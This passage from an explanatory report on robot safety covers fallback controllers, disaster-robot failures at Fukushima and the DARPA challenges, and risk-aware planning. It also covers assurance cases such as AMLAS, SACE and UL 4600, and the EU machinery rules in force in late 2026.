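The fallback motions mattered more than the choice among proposals. A simpler filter that tried only the two lifts whenever the first proposal was unsafe came within 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-10, while a filter that chose among proposals but had no lifts fell 9.5 points short. This supports the old Simplex idea of a separate, simple fallback. However, Bolla ran this comparison only with π0.5, and the filter still needed the exact simulator to determine when to use the fallback.

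The whole study took place in simulation. The critics learned from one policy, and only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals, so better data might produce better critics. The lookahead was also too slow, averaging 5 to 8 seconds when the first proposal was unsafe, while the robot needed a new decision every 0.25 seconds. Faster computers would shorten that time, but the lookahead also needs an exact simulator, which nobody has for a real home.

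### Robots already in homes

Most robots in homes are still vacuum cleaners, which are light and slow, but even they can misread a scene. In 2015, a robot vacuum in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

Humanoid robots can do more damage. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety alleged that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure rejected the allegations.

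The robot maker 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, for $20,000 or $499 a month, with first deliveries planned for 2026. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, which limits how hard it can hit someone. For chores it can't do alone, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through its cameras.

A remote operator can recognise a toddler or a caught cord better than many of the systems above, but can't see that a glass is hot, and may react too late if the connection is slow. People also make mistakes at the controls. When Brunke and colleagues had people steer an arm to move a bottle, the arm was breaking a safety rule 5% of the time without the semantic filter and never with it. People were no slower with the filter, completing the task 132 times an hour compared with 120 without it.

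## Why are disaster areas hard to give guarantees for?

A robot in a collapsed building can't always stop and wait for help when it doesn't recognise a situation, as a household robot often can. It may be standing on rubble that is about to give way, in thick smoke and without radio contact. The building no longer matches its old floor plan, and nobody can do a trial run there first. *NeBula* (2021), which describes one team's robots for underground rescue, also lists large drops, mud, water and rock that blocks radio signals as hazards.

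These conditions break different assumptions:

| Method | Assumption that fails first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | a safe action is always available | the floor sinks under a robot that has stopped |
| Shield or certificate | the model includes everything that can happen | a slab tips when the robot steps on it |
| Monitor | the sensors work | dust blinds the cameras and laser scanners |
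| Statistical test or alarm | past runs resemble the next one | no earlier building collapsed in the same way |
| Verified skills | each skill ends where the next can start | the robot finishes a climb tilted against a wall |
| Human supervision | the operator can reach the robot | concrete blocks the radio link |

Even on firm ground, stopping may not be safe. If a robot's electronics tolerate a total radiation dose of 1,000 sieverts, they last ten hours at 100 sieverts an hour, whether the robot moves or not.

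### Fukushima and the 2015 challenge

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Radiation kept people out of much of the site, so operators steered robots from a distance. One of them, Quince, climbed stairs and measured radiation until its communication cable failed that October on the third floor of a reactor building, and the operators had to leave it there. In 2015 and 2017, robots got stuck inside two of the reactors' containment vessels. In August 2024, an attempt to retrieve melted fuel debris stopped because workers had put the retrieval device's push pipes in the wrong order. The plant's owner, TEPCO, recovered its first sample that November. The sample weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes of debris.

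The disaster prompted DARPA, the US defence research agency, to hold a Robotics Challenge. In the 2015 final, each robot had an hour for eight tasks, such as driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs, while DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 19 of the 23 teams scored, and 10 earned more than half the available points. Three teams completed all eight tasks.

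The DARPA Robotics Challenge became famous for videos of robots falling over. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong and reported the answers in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a failed task or a long delay. Hurrying caused trouble for the operators, but there was no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. One robot fell after a 4-centimetre error in its estimate of the ground's height, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Three teams had software bugs that they missed despite extensive tests on replicas of the course.

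Atkeson's own team entered a two-legged robot that never fell. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and froze the robot when it seemed to be pushing itself over, which gave the remote operator enough time to step in. Stopping was a good fallback here, but the robot was standing on a solid floor and the operator could still communicate with it. On the second day, the team lost contact with the robot for at least six minutes.

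Atkeson and colleagues doubt that formal methods would have helped much, because the assumptions needed for a proof leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. They list leaking oil, dust, heat and ageing materials among the causes of errors in their own models. This is a strong objection to proving that a robot won't fall, but a weaker one for another accident at the same event, in which a robot called CHIMP lost contact with its operators during the driving task and crashed its car. CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself. Engineers can verify the rule "stop the car if the link fails" without modelling every joint of the robot.

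Of the teams that attempted every task, only two would have got through both days without someone physically rescuing the robot. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that no robot there could have coped with a site like Fukushima.

### Underground in 2021

DARPA's next rescue competition, the Subterranean Challenge, emphasised autonomy more. In the final, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including dummies of survivors, in a course of tunnels, rooms and caves. Only one person per team could control the robots. The organisers added surprises, such as an opening that closed behind a robot and an object that fell from the ceiling.

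Team CERBERUS won by using four-legged robots to find 23 of the objects. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that each of the four robots was operational for between 31% and 69% of its time on the course. Across all four robots, about half the time was spent standing still or out of action.

Several problems came from settings and omissions rather than the terrain. The team had set the threshold for reporting carbon dioxide too low, and one robot sent 30 such reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the robots, and scored no points for 18 minutes. The team also had no way to mark a three-dimensional region as forbidden, so a drone meant for the cave explored the space above the starting area instead, and a safety pilot had to land it.

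*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes an earlier round in which a robot turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all the radio units it was carrying. The units stuck out at the back, but the software's model of the robot didn't include them. Even a correct proof that the modelled robot avoided obstacles wouldn't have protected the radios.

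### Deployments and trials in 2026

*Bomberos, perros, drones, forenses* (Santesteban, 2026) reports that about 16 countries sent search and rescue teams after two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University also brought snake-shaped robots to search collapsed buildings. These robots can crawl into gaps and extend the rescuers' view, but people still steered them remotely.

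Trials now include harsher conditions. *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes the final of a Chinese rescue robot competition, in which 29 teams competed in October 2026. Four-legged robots carried heavy loads through mud and debris, and others looked for trapped people in thick smoke. One robot went through a heat test in a container that can reach about 140 degrees Celsius. This is clear progress since 2015, when most robots struggled with stairs and cinder blocks. But a competition can't show how often a robot would fail in a real collapse.

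### Planning for the worst outcomes

A robot that crosses rubble can't avoid every risky step, so it has to compare risks. Suppose it can step on a slab or on gravel. The slab costs 1 unit of time and wear if it holds, which it does 95% of the time, and 21 units if it tips. The gravel always costs 3. The average cost of the slab is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21 = 2

so a planner that compares averages chooses the slab.

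Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, which at a level α of 0.9 are the worst 10%. For the slab, half of those are tips, so the CVaR is (21 + 1)/2 = 11. For the gravel it is still 3, so the planner chooses the gravel. A lower α makes the planner accept more risk, and below 0.5 it would choose the slab.

Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, used CVaR to plan routes for wheeled and four-legged robots in the Subterranean Challenge. Their system divides the ground into cells and estimates several dangers for each, including collisions, high steps, tipping over and slipping. It treats the total cost as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

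CVaR = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/(1 − α)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point below which a share α of it lies. Poor sensor data raise σ, so the robot tends to avoid ground it has barely seen. Cells whose CVaR is above a limit count as obstacles.

Assuming a bell curve makes the calculation fast, but it can understate the risk of a rare collapse. The slab has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 4.4. At α = 0.99, the formula gives a CVaR of about 13.6, although the true average of the worst 1% of cases is 21. The 5% chance of tipping also has to be estimated, and laser scans of a slab's surface don't show what is holding it up.

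If the robot gets trapped, the system lowers α step by step until it finds a way out. If every motion it considers would end in a collision, it brakes as hard as possible to reduce the impact. In a limestone mine, the researchers forced a robot into a dangerous tilt on a pile of rubble, and it recovered by backing out the way it had come. In the competition final, the robots found paths through an imitation of an earthquake-damaged warehouse and a small cave with loose rocks. These were demonstrations and did not provide failure rates. Dixit and colleagues say the system can't predict falling debris or rubble that moves underfoot, two of the main dangers after an earthquake.

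More recent systems learn the costs. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on recordings of expert driving to find costs that make the experts' routes the lowest-cost ones. The network also learns to fill in hidden parts of the map from what the sensors measured later in each drive. It estimates how uncertain its costs are, and a simple mechanism uses these estimates during driving to adjust how much risk the planner accepts. In tests on real hardware, filling in the map and estimating risk together led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving. The tests were on off-road terrain, though, and a robot may learn little about collapsing ground from experts' routes over stable ground.

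### Proofs for decisions, tests for hardware

Robots that inspect nuclear plants, oil platforms and other hazardous sites face some of the same problems as robots in disaster areas, though these sites are more orderly. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso et al., 2021) describes how the checks depend on who controls the robot. At the JET fusion reactor in England, a team of five steers a two-armed robot remotely. Engineers can check such a system largely through physical tests, simulations and the operators' experience with it. For a drone that flies itself to points an operator has picked on an oil platform, engineers traditionally prove that the control algorithms are stable and avoid obstacles. More recently, they also test a simulated copy of the drone.

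*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on hazardous environments, recommends using the strongest methods on the most critical parts. Engineers can often prove properties of the program that makes the main decisions, such as whether to enter a room, but can rarely do so for a neural network that interprets images. The paper therefore proposes a simpler "governor", which engineers can analyse, to check the network's output before it affects the robot's movements. A monitor checks during use whether the design assumptions still hold.

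The paper suggests combining the evidence with an approach that Webster and colleagues published in 2020, which compares the results of proofs, simulations and physical tests. Suppose a robot has to leave a radioactive room before its electronics reach their dose limit. A model checker could prove that the decision program always turns back in time if the way out takes at most five minutes. Engineers could run simulations to look for layouts where it takes longer, and physical tests to measure the robot's real speed over debris. If the way out takes seven minutes in one test, the engineers put seven minutes into the model and repeat the proof.

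In 2020, Rafael Cardoso and four colleagues tried a similar mixture on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. They added a program for high-level decisions and verified different software components with different methods, some formal and some not. This approach suits a working nuclear plant, where engineers know the layout and can return to measure again. In a collapsed building, nobody can say in advance that the way out takes at most seven minutes, and that route may disappear while the robot is inside.

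### When refusing to act costs lives

If a household robot refuses to carry a cup, someone has to fetch their own tea. If a rescue robot refuses to enter a building, a trapped person may die waiting. Suppose the person's chance of survival is 80% now and falls by 5 percentage points for every hour without help. Without the robot, help takes three hours. The robot has a safe route that takes an hour and a short one that takes ten minutes, but on the short one it has a 10% chance of falling and getting stuck:

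| Choice | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| robot refuses to go | 65% |
| safe route | 75% |
| short route, if a fall only disables the robot | 78% |
| short route, if a fall also brings down rubble that kills the person | 71% |

Forbidding the robot to take a 10% risk of falling would rule out the best choice in one case and prevent a bad one in the other. An acceptable level of risk therefore depends on who would bear it and how much harm a delay would do. Rescuers can only guess at most of these numbers, but leaving them out amounts to assuming delay is harmless.

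One good reason to keep a person in charge is that people can take account of things no cost function includes, such as a faint voice behind a wall. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes Team MARBLE's system, in which robots explored independently but a human supervisor made the high-impact decisions. However, the record of 2015 shows that operators under pressure make mistakes too. Fisher and colleagues add that remote control keeps people out of danger but often makes the work slower and less accurate.

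The strongest argument for autonomy is that radio links fail. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), an account of another Subterranean Challenge team, found that the team's most successful robots worked beyond communication range for long periods. But nobody can correct a robot's mistakes while it is out of contact, so Fisher and colleagues argue that greater autonomy requires much stronger verification.

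Many teams have chosen something in between. In 2015, the second-placed team used what The Robot Report calls a sliding scale of autonomy, with the operator taking over when the robot ran into trouble. Team CERBERUS gave its robots cautious settings for a practice run, and one did not climb a short flight of stairs, so the supervisor gave it a target on the stairs directly. The next day, the team also kept its robots within radio range. This caution clearly reduced how much they explored. They scored 6 points instead of 7, but that difference is too small to mean much.

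An operator can reasonably be allowed to relax limits that protect only the robot, such as a maximum slope. Limits that protect people should be harder to change, because an operator looking through a dusty camera may not know who is under the rubble. The operator can't relax any limits once the robot loses contact, so the team has to decide beforehand what the robot may do alone. In the 2021 final, CERBERUS gave each robot between 5 and 13 minutes to explore before it had to turn back, whether or not it was still in contact.

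## How is the evidence turned into a decision to deploy?

Someone also has to decide whether to deploy a robot at all, given a proof about its brakes, a few hundred test trips and a monitor. In many safety-critical industries, engineers write down the reasoning behind such a decision in an assurance case, also called a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) credits the modern form to Kelly's research in the late 1990s.

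The case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. The evidence consists of proofs, test results and records from use, and the argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of this, for example that the testers used only half-full cups.

### A short case for the tea robot

Suppose the claim is "if a person or pet gets in the way while the robot is carrying a drink, the robot stops before they touch". The argument has three steps:

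| Step | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot detects them in time and its brakes work, it stops before contact | a proof about the fallback controller, for braking of at least 1 m/s² and people who walk at up to 1 m/s | a child runs |
| The robot detects people and pets in time | 299 staged encounters without a miss | real homes differ from the staged scenes |
| The brakes work as the proof assumes | a runtime check that compares each change in speed with the model and lowers the speed limit after a shortfall | the first shortfall happens with someone in front of the robot |

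The evidence is weakest for detection. After 299 clean encounters, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the robot misses at most 1% of people and pets. At 20 encounters a day, it could still miss one every five days on average, and a better proof about braking wouldn't change this. Nothing checks detection while the robot is in use, either. The engineers could stage thousands more encounters, but it may take less work to make a miss less harmful by putting a lid on the cup.

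### Where the case applies

The case covers only an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the robot is meant to work. For the tea robot, this might be "one storey, hard dry floors, lights on, no more than five people and one dog".

A factory can keep its floor within such limits, but a family probably won't. The list also contains only conditions somebody thought of, so it doesn't rule out a toddler on a scooter. If the engineers instead exclude everything they haven't listed, the robot will rarely be inside its domain, because every home contains something unlisted. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that a complete definition could be intractable for an open world.

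Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026) therefore asks for two arguments: that the system is safe inside its domain, and that it remains safe enough outside it. For the second, the system must recognise the boundary, often through an indirect measurement. For example, a car can use its automatic wipers to judge whether the rain is too heavy, provided they switch to their fastest setting before the rain reaches the limit. The tea robot has no moisture sensor, but it can infer from weak braking that the floor is wet.

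Measurements are noisy and late, so the monitor needs a margin. If the domain requires 50 lux of light, the robot could stop below 60 and resume only above 80, so that a passing cloud doesn't make it stop and start repeatedly. Some boundaries are also vague. SACE gives the example of a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and then meets sleet.

When no sensor measures a condition, a monitor can test statistically whether the camera images resemble the training data. This test might detect the scooter. It would probably miss a hot glass that looks like a cold one, and it might raise an alarm over new curtains.

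Developers also have to plan what the system does once it is outside its domain. It might return, hand over to a person, or enter a basic safe mode, as a satellite does when it turns its panels to the sun and waits for commands. Handing over can be dangerous, for instance if a ship's autopilot gives up control when the crew isn't ready. The tea robot could put the cup on a high surface and call its owner. A rescue robot in a collapsed building may be outside any domain anyone could have written down beforehand, so most of its safety case would have to consist of this second argument.

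### Methods for systems that learn

SACE covers the whole machine, and its companion AMLAS covers the learned parts. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides AMLAS into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces one part of the argument. The requirements stage, for example, turns "identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away" into something engineers can test on a network, such as a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% too large in any dimension. According to *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), AMLAS has been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

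AMLAS mainly addresses networks that learn offline from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones. The developers ran 1,000 random trials and accepted the policy, which had reached the goal in 60.2% of them.

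A separate verification team, whose plan the developers weren't allowed to see, then ran 500 random trials and used another 5,000 to build a Markov model for a model checker. The results of both the random trials and the model checking met the requirements. But when the team started the vehicle close to the obstacle in 250 further trials, it reached the goal in only 57.6% of them and spent an average of 23.5 steps in risky zones. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should revise their training and test plans.

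Even the checks that passed are weaker evidence than they appear. The success rate in the 500 random trials was 60.8%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 65%, so the trials don't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The time in risky zones averaged 15.5 steps, but many missions could still have exceeded 20. The printed formulas for the model checker also mix up the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably an error in the write-up, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to catch it.

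UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, prescribes what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle must contain. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use and tied to claims in the case. Suppose the tea robot's case includes the claim that it bumps into someone on at most one trip in 1,000. A fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day should then average no more than 20 bumps a day. If there are 40 in one day, the claim is almost certainly false, even if nobody was hurt. If the claim were true and bumps were independent, such a day would occur less than once in 10,000 days.

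The newest proposal came out of Shonan Seminar 235, a research meeting in Japan. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues described an "assurance stack" that combines testing, formal verification, and a system design with explicit interfaces. All three feed into a Simplex architecture that runs on the machine. The design determines what the architecture's monitor can observe, testing helps set its alarm thresholds, and verification provides the rules it enforces. Large neural networks may generate candidate specifications or monitors, but an independent checker has to accept them.

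The stack would come with a continuous assurance case, in which data collected during use can strengthen or overturn a claim. *ACCESS* (2024) works towards this by linking a case to the engineering files it depends on, so software can re-evaluate the case automatically. Its example is an underwater robot.

These methods differ in what they require when a system learns after release:

| Method | Requirement after release |
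|---|---|
| AMLAS | repeat the deployment stage for every update, and monitor the assumptions behind the case throughout use |
| AMLAS for reinforcement learning | no separate procedure for learning in use |
| SACE | none, because it covers only work done before release |
| UL 4600 | keep measuring the indicators, and revise the case when one contradicts a claim |
| Shonan stack | redo the parts of the case that depend on what changed |

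Repeating AMLAS's deployment stage is feasible for a monthly update. It would be much harder for a fleet like the one in *SOP*, which receives new policies while it works, unless most of the testing is automatic.

The Shonan approach would save a lot of work if engineers could reliably tell which evidence an update affects. For the tea robot, a new policy leaves the proof and the brake check valid, but it may invalidate the detection tests, for instance if it makes the robot take corners faster. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that there are no general rules yet for deciding which evidence is affected. Such rules would be harder to write for an agent that also changes its memory or tools.

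### Do assurance cases invite wishful thinking?

People who have to show that a robot is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the criticisms of assurance cases, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and poor ways of expressing uncertainty. A well-known example of the bias is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and the official review found that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

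Defenders of written safety cases can reply that the bias doesn't come from writing the argument down. Engineers who release a robot without a written case still have reasons for thinking it safe, but nobody else can examine those reasons. A written case can also include a search for defeaters, preferably by people who didn't build the system. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the hidden tests near the obstacle exposed the policy's weakness only after the developers had accepted it.

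Listing doubts about a safety case is useful if the reviewers can stop a release. If they can't, the list may only make the case look thorough. Indicators measured in use are harder to dismiss, but they come too late to protect the first person who gets hurt.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. It requires manufacturers to involve an independent assessment body in approving any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning a part that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A learning machine must also stay within its defined task and space, and neither the machine nor its operator may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

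These rules favour designs in which the policy learns but the safety mechanism doesn't. ASTM's F3269 separates the two in a similar way for aircraft. A manufacturer that uses a fixed monitor and fallback controller may be able to argue that its robot has no self-evolving safety component. That would be harder to argue for a filter like KNOWS, which relies on the policy's own attention head to determine what to protect.

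A change after sale can require a new assessment if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. A manufacturer therefore has reason to include later learning in its original risk assessment. That assessment would probably cover smoother driving within the old speed limit, but it might not cover a newly learned ability to climb stairs.

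In July 2026, an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The postponement doesn't delay the Machinery Regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a trade guide from September 2026.

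None of the five ISO standards for humanoid and legged robots covered in the guide had been published when it was written. One was the new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, which would cover the tea robot. It reached the final approval stage in July 2025, and the 2014 edition remains current until it is published. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* includes physical contact with people in its scope and excludes industrial and medical robots.

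Robots that have to balance are a particular problem because most existing standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still (IEEE, 2025). Cutting the power makes many such machines safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Even so, companies are forecast to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026 (Robotics & Automation News, *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026).

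ISO 25785-1, which will cover self-balancing robots in industry, was still a committee draft in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be ready before mid-2028. It also won't help much with disaster areas, because the planned European version, as listed by the German standards body DIN, excludes extreme climates, underground use and nuclear sites.

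If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for certain legal requirements, its product is presumed to meet those requirements. Where no such standard exists, the manufacturer has to show directly that its robot meets them, for example with an assurance case.
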